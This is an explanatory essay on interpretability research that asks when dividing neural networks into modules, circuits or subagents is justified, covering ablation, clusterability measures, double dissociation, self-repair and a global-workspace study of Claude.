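# Describing neural networks as collections of interacting parts: when it is accurate and when it misleads

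## What it claims to say that a network is made of parts

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Its designers choose the form of the function, and a training procedure then sets the constants, so nobody specifies in advance how the finished network will work. People who study trained networks describe them in terms borrowed from engineering, neuroscience and psychology. Nearly all of these descriptions divide the network into parts, such as neurons, layers, circuits, modules, experts, and sometimes small agents with their own aims. Some of these descriptions are much stronger claims than others.

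DeepSeek-R1 has been described as a collection of parts in at least four ways. It is a language model, a network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025. An engineer can describe it as a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) uses that description and also divides the model into "experts", parallel subnetworks of which a router activates 8 out of 256. As a result, only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active at a time, according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). Other researchers describe circuits, small groups of parts that carry out a task together. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) looked for "reasoning heads" in two smaller models that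 DeepSeek had distilled from R1. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) examined R1's reasoning for questions and answers, shifts of perspective and conflicts between perspectives. Taken literally, a society of thought is a set of competing subagents.

Anyone can check the layers and the experts against the program code, but claims about the reasoning heads or the debaters need another kind of evidence because the code doesn't list them.

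### Neurons, the residual stream and ablation

The adjustable constants are the network's weights, or parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes, and they change with the input. A neuron is a unit that takes a weighted sum of incoming numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to it and outputs the result.

R1 and most other current language models are transformers. For each token a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which the successive layers update. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describe two main kinds of machinery that do the updating. Attention heads mostly carry information from one token's position to another's. Blocks of neurons called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately; in R1 the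 experts take their place. Every head and every MLP adds its output to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer L is

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L),

where h_0 is the vector for the input token, a_k is what the attention heads of layer k add, and m_k is what the MLP of layer k adds. The formula makes a transformer look agreeably like a sum of parts. But each term depends on everything that earlier layers have put into the stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares the stream to a public highway, since every head and every neuron reads from it and writes back to it. Nothing in the design walls one head off from a later one.

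A part can also be a subspace, meaning the span of one or more directions in the space of activations, rather than a set of neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations x and y, and the network uses x + y for job A and x − y for job B. Setting x to zero disrupts both jobs. Replacing x with (x − y)/2 and y with (y − x)/2 makes the sum zero but leaves the difference unchanged, so job A is lost and job B is unaffected. The jobs use separate directions, although both neurons take part in both. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) argues that researchers who inspect neurons one at a time will miss divisions of this kind.

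A further complication is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is, roughly, a pattern in the activations that tracks a concept and affects how the network acts on it. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles, and a network could use these to represent the extra features. Because the directions overlap, the features would interfere with each other somewhat. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work in which neurons with mixed responses appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Superposition also doesn't settle whether a network's jobs are separable. Saha and colleagues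 point out that it concerns how features share space, which is a separate question from whether an experimenter could disrupt one computation and spare another.

The usual test is ablation, in which the experimenter removes a component and looks at what the network can no longer do. Zero-ablation sets the component's output to zero. The component may never output zero in normal running, so many researchers prefer mean ablation, which substitutes an average output. *ObserverBench* (2026), for example, takes the average over reference prompts built on the same template. The experiment also needs a control, because removing any sizeable piece will probably make the network worse at something. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared each ablation with the removal of a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs.

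### Components, modules and subagents

In the weakest sense, saying that a network is made of parts means only that it can be divided into components. This is true of every network, and there are countless ways to divide one. R1, for example, can be divided into its odd-numbered and even-numbered neurons. The claim predicts only the direct effect of changing a component. If an attention head is removed, the residual stream loses the term that head added, but the claim doesn't predict which abilities will suffer.

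To call a component a module is to say more. A module does an identifiable job, and an experimenter can change or remove it with little effect on the other jobs. So the claim predicts what will fail and also what will survive, and the prediction about survival is the demanding half. (Neuroscientists have a stricter test, double dissociation, in which damage to each of two parts impairs a different function and spares the other.)

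One well-studied example is how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", where the next word should be "Bob". *ObserverBench* lists the attention heads that earlier researchers had connected with this ability. Three "Name Movers" make the right name more likely, eight "Backup Name Movers" compensate when the main path is weak, and two "Negative Name Movers" make a name less likely. If the Name Movers are a module, removing them should hurt completions of this sort without affecting unrelated abilities, such as closing brackets. But because the backup heads can compensate, an experimenter who ablates only the three main heads may see a small loss and wrongly conclude that they played no part in the task.

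A subagent is a component with its own goals, which it pursues alongside or against other components. Calling a component a subagent means making predictions about conditions that nobody has yet tested. If the subagent's usual route to a goal is blocked, it should find another, and if its rivals are weakened, the behaviour of the whole network should shift towards what the subagent favours. Calling the component a module implies neither prediction, only which behaviour stops when the component is removed.

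Evidence for a subagent would have to show a part pursuing one end by a range of new means. The backup heads fall well short of that. They look a little like a subagent because they support the right name when the first route to it fails, but they are a fixed substitute for one known failure, like a hospital generator that comes on when the mains fail.

### Simon's building

Separability comes in degrees. The standard account is Simon's (1962) *The Architecture of Complexity*, which describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. At the start, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the temperature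 is nearly the same throughout the building.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately as though the others were absent, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior. For example, once the temperature has evened out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures, without one in every cubicle.

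Four cubicles are enough to show the arithmetic. A1 and A2 share one room, and B1 and B2 share another. Each entry below is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The temperature of each cubicle changes at a rate equal to the sum, over the other three, of the entry for that pair times the difference in temperature. Subtracting the equation for A2 from the one for A1 shows that the temperature gap between them shrinks at the rate 2 × (1 + 0.01) = 2.02. Averaging over each room shows that the gap between the two rooms shrinks at the rate 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. Temperatures therefore even out about fifty times faster within a room than between the rooms.

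If the cubicles start at 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees, someone who studies only room A will predict 25.7 and 24.3 degrees for A1 and A2 after one unit of time. The full equations give 25.3 and 23.9, so ignoring room B causes an error of less than half a degree in each prediction.

If every 0.01 is raised to 0.5, the prediction from room A alone doesn't change, because it never used those entries. But the true temperatures are now 16.6 and 16.1, so the prediction is off by eight or nine degrees. Each cubicle now exchanges as much heat with the other room (two entries of 0.5) as with its own (one entry of 1). The rates of settling are 3 and 2, so there is no longer a period when room A has settled but room B has not yet noticeably affected it. A program that searched the table for clusters would still find the same two rooms, because 1 is larger than 0.5. The grouping is real, but it no longer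 justifies studying each room separately.

Simon says that where to draw the line depends on how much error one can tolerate. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) accordingly places systems on a continuum from fully decomposable to integrated. The heat-flow rates in a building are constant, but two attention heads in a network may not interact on one prompt and then interact strongly on the next, so a table of interactions made from one set of inputs may fail on another.

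Simon also worries that we may largely fail to observe or understand complex systems that lack this layered structure, because following them would exceed our memory and powers of calculation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) similarly remarks that without modularity, nobody could decompose a network into separable functional units. So the fact that researchers looking for parts keep finding some is weaker evidence that networks are made of parts than it seems.

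### Four ways to mislead

Describing a network as interacting parts is misleading if the parts are not separable, if another division fits equally well, if a part is labeled with the wrong function, or if goals are attributed to a part that does not have them.

The 0.5 entries describe parts that can't be separated, and Li and Subramani found something close to this in real language models. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, zeroed them, and measured accuracy. For circuits built from heads and whole MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits for different tasks contained mostly the same MLP blocks. Simon found a similar exception in economics. Most industries deal heavily with a few others,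 but consumption is strongly linked to nearly all of them, so he had to adjust his notion of decomposability.

Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks than circuits made of heads and blocks, but they had little in common from one example to the next. Li and Subramani counted a unit as part of a task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of the examples. With the first method, such units made up a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit at the level of heads and blocks, but only 3.9% at the level of neurons. Little of a neuron-level circuit could therefore be identified as the part that does the task.

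Rival divisions are easiest to see in the table. If every entry were 1, A1 would belong with B1 as much as with A2, and any pairing would be the analyst's choice. Li and Subramani's two methods, applied to the same task in the same model, produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.23 (the share of all units in either circuit that belong to both). Circuits for two different tasks, both found by the first method, overlapped by 0.56. So the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task. We can't rule out from these figures alone that one method is just worse. Still, a reader who saw only one of the two circuits wouldn't know that the other existed.

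A part can be real and still have the wrong label. *Thinking Sparks!* treats a change in performance after ablation as strong causal evidence that its reasoning heads belong to the reasoning circuit. In the smaller of its two R1-derived models, zeroing these heads lowered all four benchmark scores, as expected if the heads support reasoning. In the larger, three of the four scores went up, one of them from 40.0 to 53.3. That rise may be noise, since scores on that benchmark move in steps of a thirtieth and the change could amount to four more right answers out of thirty. But a change in either direction shows at most that the heads affect the score, not what they are for. In the smaller model, zeroing a comparison set of heads, which the researchers had identified using trivia questions, drove every reasoning score to zero. That would be unexpected if those heads handled only trivia.

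The remaining error is attributing goals to the wrong thing, and describing R1's reasoning as a "society of thought" invites it. The text R1 writes does contain conflicting perspectives, but a single novelist can also write both sides of a quarrel. Showing that these perspectives correspond to subagents in the network would require evidence about its components and how they behave when researchers intervene on them.

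A false description can still be a good one. Simon's example is the theory of perfect gases, which treats molecules as independent. Molecules in real gases are not independent, but the theory approximately describes those gases when they are not too dense. The false assumption is acceptable because users know which quantities the theory gets nearly right, over what range, and how to tell when they are outside that range. Barez and colleagues similarly defend the idea that concepts are straight-line directions in activation space as an approximation that holds in some settings.

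How much justification a description needs depends on how it will be used. A researcher who calls some heads "reasoning heads" to decide where to look next risks wasting an afternoon. An engineer who zeroes a circuit to remove a dangerous ability is relying on that circuit being separable from the rest of the model. If it isn't, zeroing it may damage other abilities, or backup heads may keep the dangerous one running. *ObserverBench* makes a related distinction between predicting an ablation's effect and choosing which ablation to carry out; success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Describing parts as having goals can be useful in the same limited way. Saying that a critic in R1 "disagreed" with its first answer is fair shorthand for two passages of text, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone could find the critic in the weights and switch it off.

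## Modules as densely connected groups of neurons

Showing by ablation that a component is a module takes many experiments. Studying the wiring takes less work, because the network's weights fully specify it. Some researchers therefore start by defining a module structurally, as a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to everything else. They usually call such a group a cluster. If a network's clusters matched the functions it performs, an analyst could find the modules without running the network.

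### The normalised cut

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, draw the network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and the strength of the connection between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight between them. They score a division into groups X_1 to X_k by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = W(X_1, rest)/vol(X_1) + … + W(X_k, rest)/vol(X_k).

W(X_i, rest) is the total weight of the connections that leave group i. The volume, vol(X_i), is the sum of the connection weights of every neuron in the group, so a connection inside the group counts twice, once for each neuron it joins. A low n-cut means that little of the weight crosses between groups.

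In a network of four neurons, a1, a2, b1 and b2, the connections a1–a2 and b1–b2 have weight 5, and a1–b1 and a2–b2 have weight 1. Each neuron's weights sum to 6, so any pair has a volume of 12. Grouping the neurons by letter leaves a total weight of 2 between the groups, so the n-cut is 2/12 + 2/12 = 0.33. Grouping them by number leaves 10, so the n-cut is 10/12 + 10/12 = 1.67.

Dividing by the number of groups makes the score easier to read. Pick a group at random, then pick one of the connection ends in it, with heavier connections more likely. The n-cut divided by k is the probability that this connection leads out of the group: one in six for the letters, five in six for the numbers. (Simon's nearly decomposable building, split into its two rooms, gives 2% when the leaks are 0.01 and 50% when they are 0.5.)

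A large network has too many possible groupings to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use an approximate method called spectral clustering. It gives strongly connected neurons similar coordinates, then groups neurons whose coordinates are close. The coordinates come from the eigenvectors of the normalised graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the connection weights. In the example, one eigenvector gives +1 to both a neurons and −1 to both b neurons. Its eigenvalue is 1/3, which is also the n-cut of the grouping by letter. In general, low eigenvalues mean the graph is easy to divide.

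### Clusters in trained networks

If a network has a few large weights and most are near zero, some clusters will appear by chance, so a low n-cut alone doesn't show that training organised the network. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, usually 50 times per network, and tested whether the trained network had a lower n-cut than the shuffled versions.

They worked with image classifiers, most of them small by current standards. The simplest had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. They pruned some networks, gradually removing 90% of the weights, and trained some with dropout, which silences randomly chosen neurons at each training step. In these simple networks, pruning and dropout both lowered the n-cut, and dropout also widened the gap between the network and shuffled versions of it.

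With ten groups, the pruned digit classifiers averaged an n-cut of 7.14 without dropout, against 7.40 for their shuffles, and 6.69 with dropout, against 7.42. All twenty networks had a lower n-cut than every one of 320 shuffles, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Dividing the scores by ten gives the average share of a group's connection weight that led outside the group, which was about 71% without dropout and 67% with it, compared with 74% after shuffling. An analyst who studied one of these groups alone would ignore most of its connections.

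There were plenty of exceptions:

- L1 and L2 regularisation, which penalise large weights, had irregular effects and sometimes left networks less clusterable than their shuffles.
- In small convolutional networks, pruning didn't improve the comparison with shuffles at all.
- Larger convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, mostly looked no better than their shuffles unless the researchers used both dropout and pruning.
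- When the researchers asked for two groups, none of the digit or clothing classifiers stood out significantly.

On the other hand, six large classifiers that other researchers had trained on the ImageNet photographs all beat at least 99 of 100 shuffles.

Filan and colleagues also tried to connect wiring to function. They put two digits side by side in one image and trained networks to give the sum of the digits modulo 10, a task where it could help to process each half separately and combine the results at the end. For comparison, they used images whose halves always showed the same digit. Networks trained on the sum task were more clusterable relative to their shuffles, but their n-cuts were no lower. This weakly supports the idea that separate subtasks produce separate clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) had found that, for a given dataset and training method,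 how clustered a network was, as measured by n-cut, was roughly independent of its accuracy.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, reached a gloomier verdict with a different measure. They take the weight matrix between two layers, divide the neurons on both sides into k clusters, and compute

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

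Squaring the weights makes large ones count for more. In the four-neuron example, the letter grouping scores 50/52, or about 0.96, even though connections between the groups make up a sixth of the total unsquared weight.

A network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.6 with two clusters, where assigning neurons at random to equal clusters would give 0.5. Pythia-70m, a small language model, also scored 0.60 with two clusters, and 0.24 with four, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. Golechha and colleagues call such clusters "highly enmeshed". Even the score of 0.6 may overstate how modular the networks are, since the clusters need not be equal in size. If one cluster had 72% of the neurons on each side and the other had 28%, weights of uniform size would score 0.6 with no structure.

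The two papers don't really conflict. A network can be reliably more clustered than a shuffled copy of itself and still be far from separable. The n-cuts in the first paper already showed this.

### Why noise favours separate wiring

The researchers who found dropout's effect in 2020 had expected it to make networks less clustered. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) offer an explanation in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. They trained small networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output was a separate nonlinear function of one input. Four parallel channels would solve this task, but ordinary training didn't produce them. Instead, the early layers mixed the inputs and the later layers undid the mixing.

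Qian and colleagues then added random noise to each neuron's activation h during training, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. Constant noise (α = 0) left the wiring mixed, but noise that grew with |h| (α = 1 or 2) produced four nearly separate channels.

For a network with one hidden layer, the extra squared error due to the noise is

ΔL = σ² Σ w_ij² |h_j|^α,

where σ sets the strength of the noise and w_ij is the weight from hidden neuron j to output i. When α = 0 the activations drop out, leaving an ordinary penalty on squared weights. That penalty stays the same if the network rotates its hidden signals into a mixture, so mixing costs nothing. When α is above zero, each neuron's activity multiplies the penalty on its outgoing weights, and in networks with suitable nonlinear neurons, mixing does have a cost. The researchers added a similar term to the training loss, with no actual noise,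 and again got separate channels.

Dropout, like α = 2 noise, disturbs neurons more when they are more active. If a neuron with activation h is silenced with probability p, the mean squared disturbance is ph². Qian and colleagues confirmed that dropout produced modular wiring on their task. This effect may well explain why Filan and colleagues saw lower n-cuts with dropout, although their image classifiers had no known set of independent subtasks for the clusters to match.

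It is less clear that this would help with large networks. The number of training examples needed before the channels appeared rose exponentially with the number of independent functions, and stronger noise made the network worse at its task. The study's most impressive result, on generalisation, comes from networks built with separate channels from the start. These learned a bell-shaped function of two inputs from two quadrants of a circle and usually got the other two quadrants right, while fully connected networks did much worse there. But two or three of every 20 modular networks learned a different function that fitted the training quadrants and failed on the rest. The experiment shows the value of having the right channels in advance, but it doesn't test whether training can find them.

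A network that mixes four signals and then unmixes them computes the same four independent functions as one with four separate channels, so tangled wiring in a diagram doesn't show whether the functions depend on one another.

### Training for separation

If clusters don't form on their own, researchers can train a network to form them. Filan and colleagues did this by penalising the low eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian. Without pruning, the penalty reduced the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but shuffling the new networks' weights reduced it further, to 8.14. The penalty had produced weights that cluster easily in almost any order, and they clustered less well in their trained order than in a random one. The penalty worked better with pruning. The average n-cut was 5.51, compared with 6.31 for shuffled weights, and seven of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles,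 though test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

Golechha and colleagues subtract a multiple of C from the usual training loss, so concentrating large weights inside the clusters lowers the resulting loss. They fix the clusters beforehand as equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. Starting from clusters an algorithm found in the network gave no lasting advantage. The researchers therefore choose the boundaries, and training makes the network conform to them.

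Two epochs (passes through the data) of further training raised Pythia-70m's score from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters, and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight. A one-layer transformer learned to solve addition modulo 113 completely with every component fully clustered. Although its wiring was very different from that of ordinary networks trained on this task, it seems to have learned the same algorithm, based on sine and cosine waves, that earlier researchers had found in them.

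The clearest benefit of the clustering term was smaller circuits. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, the researchers removed the connections that didn't contribute to recognising it and counted the parameters that remained. Without the clustering term, the circuits had on average 61.25% more parameters. Deleting the links between clusters can't fully explain this difference, since those links made up only 1,024 of the 271,424 parameters (about 0.4%), so the network trained with the term had also come to do the task in a more compact way.

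However, the clusters didn't develop distinct functions. Golechha and colleagues trained a clustered version of Gemma, Google's small open model, on chemistry questions sorted by topic. No cluster specialised in a topic, and the clustered model was worse at the questions. The results for GPT-2 are harder to interpret. The main text says that in the clustered model only one or two clusters could handle most examples alone, but an appendix says the same graph shows that, for many examples, three of the four clusters could.

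Golechha and colleagues conclude that the clusters "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". In an earlier version of the abstract, they claimed "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" and called the approach a promising direction. Only the claim that the circuits are smaller has held up well. They suggest that their measure may work at the wrong level of detail, and that a useful method would have to detect subtasks first.

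### What a shared channel does to clusters

Transformers pose a further difficulty because their parts communicate through the residual stream. If we remove the two links of weight 1 from the four-neuron example, the n-cut of the letter grouping falls to zero. Suppose we then add a shared unit s, representing the residual stream, with a connection of weight 5 to each of the four neurons. There are still no direct connections between the a neurons and the b neurons, but half of each pair's connection weight now goes to s, and a signal from a1 can reach b1 in two steps. An analyst who leaves s out of the graph will still report a perfect separation.

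Including the shared channel can instead overstate how strongly neurons are connected. One neuron's effect on another through the residual stream depends on how the direction the first writes to lines up with the direction the second reads from. If a1 adds its output along (1, 1) and b1 reads along (1, −1), the effect is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, even though both neurons have full-strength connections to both coordinates of the stream. The n-cut uses absolute values, so it does not account for this cancellation.

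The shared channel may also have its own organisation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such organisation in models made by the AI company Anthropic, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work in isolation and a small shared space that broadcasts selected information to all of them.

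To find such a space, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer affects the model's output, at that position and at later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. This gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Pushing the stream along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at some point. A small number of these directions, typically no more than 25 at once, can account for part of the stream. The researchers call that part the J-space, after the Jacobian, the matrix of these effects. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the stream.

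Changing the directions changes what the model says, as expected, because the researchers chose them for that effect. The tests on unspoken steps are more informative. The model answers 8 when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, it answered 6, although neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer. On 90 prompts of this type, they took a separately obtained representation of the unspoken concept and divided it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. Swapping the inside part redirected the answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part, which was much larger, redirected it on 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space contents fixed.

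The evidence for broadcast is more mixed. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, as expected if several processes read the same entry. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the shared space, or the method may find the wrong directions for them. The researchers leave both possibilities open.

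Other tasks seem to bypass the space. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its "Spanish" entry with "French". When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it had access to the text's language by some route that the swap didn't affect.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison with the brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They wrote this commentary after several exchanges with one of the researchers, while the paper it discusses was still changing, partly in response to their queries. It should therefore be read as part of that paper's review, not as an independent replication.

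Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole arrangement that the theory describes. They have evidence for a hub but not for the isolated modules it is supposed to connect, and they note that a transformer has "no obviously separable input processors". There are more token directions than dimensions in the stream, and together they may span all of it, so the hub, called the J-space, is defined by which few directions are active at a time. It is not a cluster of neurons, so grouping neurons by n-cut could not isolate it.

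Wiring can still provide evidence if researchers measure it along the right directions. Gurnee and colleagues report that the token directions line up with the weights of earlier and later layers more broadly than other directions do, as we would expect if many parts of the network write and read this format. But the Spanish passage suggests that the network uses different links for different tasks, which a clusterability score computed from fixed weights would not show.

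### From wiring to function

If no path of connections leads from one group of neurons to another, through the shared channel or otherwise, we can be sure that the first group can't influence the second. Researchers can build networks that contain such groups, as Qian and colleagues did, but this inference can rarely be used in a trained transformer.

Unless two groups of neurons have no connections between them, the size of the weights connecting them is a poor guide to how much one affects the other. A weight of 1 from a neuron with an activation of 100 contributes more to the next neuron's input than a weight of 5 from a neuron with an activation of 2. The n-cut depends only on the weights, so it doesn't take activations into account.

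The score can change even when the network's function doesn't. Many networks use neurons that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change what the network computes. Suppose a1 and b2 are in one layer and feed a2 and b1 in the next. Multiplying a2's incoming weights by ten turns 5 and 1 into 50 and 10, and raises the n-cut of the letter grouping from 0.33 to 0.62. If a2's outgoing weights, which are not part of the example, are divided by ten, the network still gives the same output for every input. To keep the resulting clusters meaningful, Filan and colleagues normalised the weights before applying their clustering penalty.

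Clusters are still useful as candidate modules. A group of neurons more densely connected than those in shuffled versions of the network is a more promising candidate than a random set of the same size, and there is less to search in a smaller circuit. Ablation is still needed to test whether a candidate has a distinct function.

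## Modules as functions that can be damaged separately

If a network can no longer add after an experimenter removes a component, the component may be an adder, or it may support every ability, with addition depending on it most. Neuroscientists have the same problem when a patient loses an ability after a brain injury. Their standard test is the double dissociation, in which each of two injuries impairs a function that the other spares. Saha and colleagues base their definition of modularity on this test. The definition doesn't refer to wiring, so a network with no visible clusters could still count as modular.

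### From damage to modules

A double dissociation shows that a network has one module for function A and another for function B only if four things are true:

1. Removing component X impairs A and spares B, and removing component Y impairs B and spares A.
2. The rest of the network carries on as it did before the removal.
3. One resource shared by both functions could not produce this pattern.
4. Only a module for A and a module for B could produce it.

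Neuroscientists look for a pattern with two halves: task A does worse without X than without Y, and task B does worse without Y than without X. A single shared resource that helps both tasks can't produce both halves. Suppose A and B both improve as one quantity rises, such as the number of working neurons. If removing X leaves less of it than removing Y does, both tasks must do at least as badly without X as without Y, so B can't do worse without Y. One half of the pattern is much weaker evidence of separate modules, because if A is harder than B, mild damage may stop A and spare B even though the same neurons do both tasks.

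A network can show a double dissociation without having a separate module for each function. Suppose ten neurons, numbered 1 to 10, support functions A and B, with neuron n giving 11 − n units of support to A and n units to B. Each function receives 55 units in total and keeps working as long as it loses less than a fifth of them. Removing neurons 1 to 3 takes 27 units (49%) from A and only 6 (11%) from B, so A fails and B survives. Removing neurons 8 to 10 does the reverse. This is a double dissociation, but every neuron supports both functions and no natural boundary divides the neurons into two groups. An experimenter who removed them one at a time would find the gradient, because those in the middle matter about equally to both functions.

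### A reading network and a games chip

David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) describes a network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. One set of connections led from spelling to meaning, and another cleaned up the result by pulling a garbled meaning towards the nearest one the network had learned. Damage to the clean-up connections impaired the reading of concrete words more than abstract ones, and damage to the connections from spelling did the opposite, although the network had no component for either kind of word. Concrete words have richer meanings, so the network relied more on the clean-up connections to read them. When the connections from spelling were damaged, the clean-up connections could still correct the meanings of concrete words, but they helped less with abstract ones.

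The network had parts with different functions, but naming those functions after the word lists that revealed the difference would be a mistake.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) deliberately made the same mistake in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the chip that ran early Atari video games, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three games still ran. Some removals stopped one game but not the others. Transistors carry out elementary logical operations, and the games differ in their software. Presumably a game fails alone when it needs some operation that the others don't use, or don't use in the same way. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might instead conclude that a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong was specific to that game.

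The damage results are still true, but they support only the narrow prediction that removing the same transistor will stop the same game again. They can't be used to predict what will happen to a fourth game. Before calling a component the module for A, a researcher would need to test how damaging it affects new tasks that require A but otherwise differ from the original one, and many tasks that don't require A. A double dissociation needs only two tasks, which is too few to establish what either component does.

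### When later layers compensate

In both of those examples, the damage has a misleading effect. Damage can also have too little effect, because the rest of the network responds to it. In a transformer, removing one component changes the input to every later layer.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers from a language model and found that later layers often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found similar compensation for single attention heads in several families of models. The repair was incomplete, varied a lot from prompt to prompt, and sometimes more than made up for the loss. The backup Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small are a well-known example of this kind of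 repair.

Suppose a head normally adds 2.0 to the score of the correct next word, and after its removal the later layers add 1.4 more than before. The score falls by only 0.6. A researcher who treated that fall as the head's contribution would underestimate it by 70%.

Self-repair, in which the rest of a network compensates for a removed component, can distort a test for double dissociation in two ways. If the network compensates for component X's role in ability A, no dissociation will appear, even though X normally does A's work. If X normally supports both A and B but the network compensates only for its role in B, X will look specific to A. If B survives the removal of X, that therefore shows only that the network can do B without X, not that X normally has no role in B. This is enough for an engineer who wants to delete A and keep B, provided the repair is reliable, but not for someone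 trying to explain how the intact network does B.

### Learned masks and the two adders

The experimenter also has to decide what to remove. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used a training procedure to choose. They froze the weights of a trained network and gave each weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. They then trained these probabilities on one subtask, with a penalty for keeping weights. The resulting mask kept some weights and deleted the rest. It could not rescale weights, because rescaling might have created a function that the original network didn't have.

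If a masked network can perform the subtask, that shows only that the remaining weights are sufficient for it. To test whether the network needed those weights, Csordás and colleagues inverted the mask, deleting them and keeping the others. In one experiment, networks received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. Each sum had its own input and output units. The researchers tested a feedforward network, which passes signals through its layers once, and an LSTM, an older type of network that works over several time steps. Before any weights were deleted, both networks got every sum right.

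| Network | Weights deleted | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

Guessing would give 1%, so the LSTM's double dissociation is close to perfect. But the two sets of weights it separates both do addition, which the network had learned twice. A double dissociation can thus show that two parts of a network are separate without showing that they do different kinds of work. Someone who found the "addition module" in such a network and disabled it would leave another adder running.

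When the network had to add or multiply using the same input and output units, the two operations shared more weights near the input and output and fewer in between. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks specialise but rarely reuse parts, and that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They suggest that reuse is rare because it requires routing. To use one adder for both sums, the network would have to carry each pair of numbers to it in the same format and then send each answer to the right output. The weights that carry information also transform it, and the networks seem to have trouble learning to carry it unchanged.

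The same pattern appeared in a small language of commands, where "jump twice" should produce two jumps. The researchers started with networks that had learned all the combinations, then trained masks on a subset that left some combinations out. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply, even though the subset contained enough information to work out every rule. This suggests that the networks had weights for particular combinations, because the masks should have kept any general rules the networks applied. In the subset where "jump" appeared only on its own, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for jumping.

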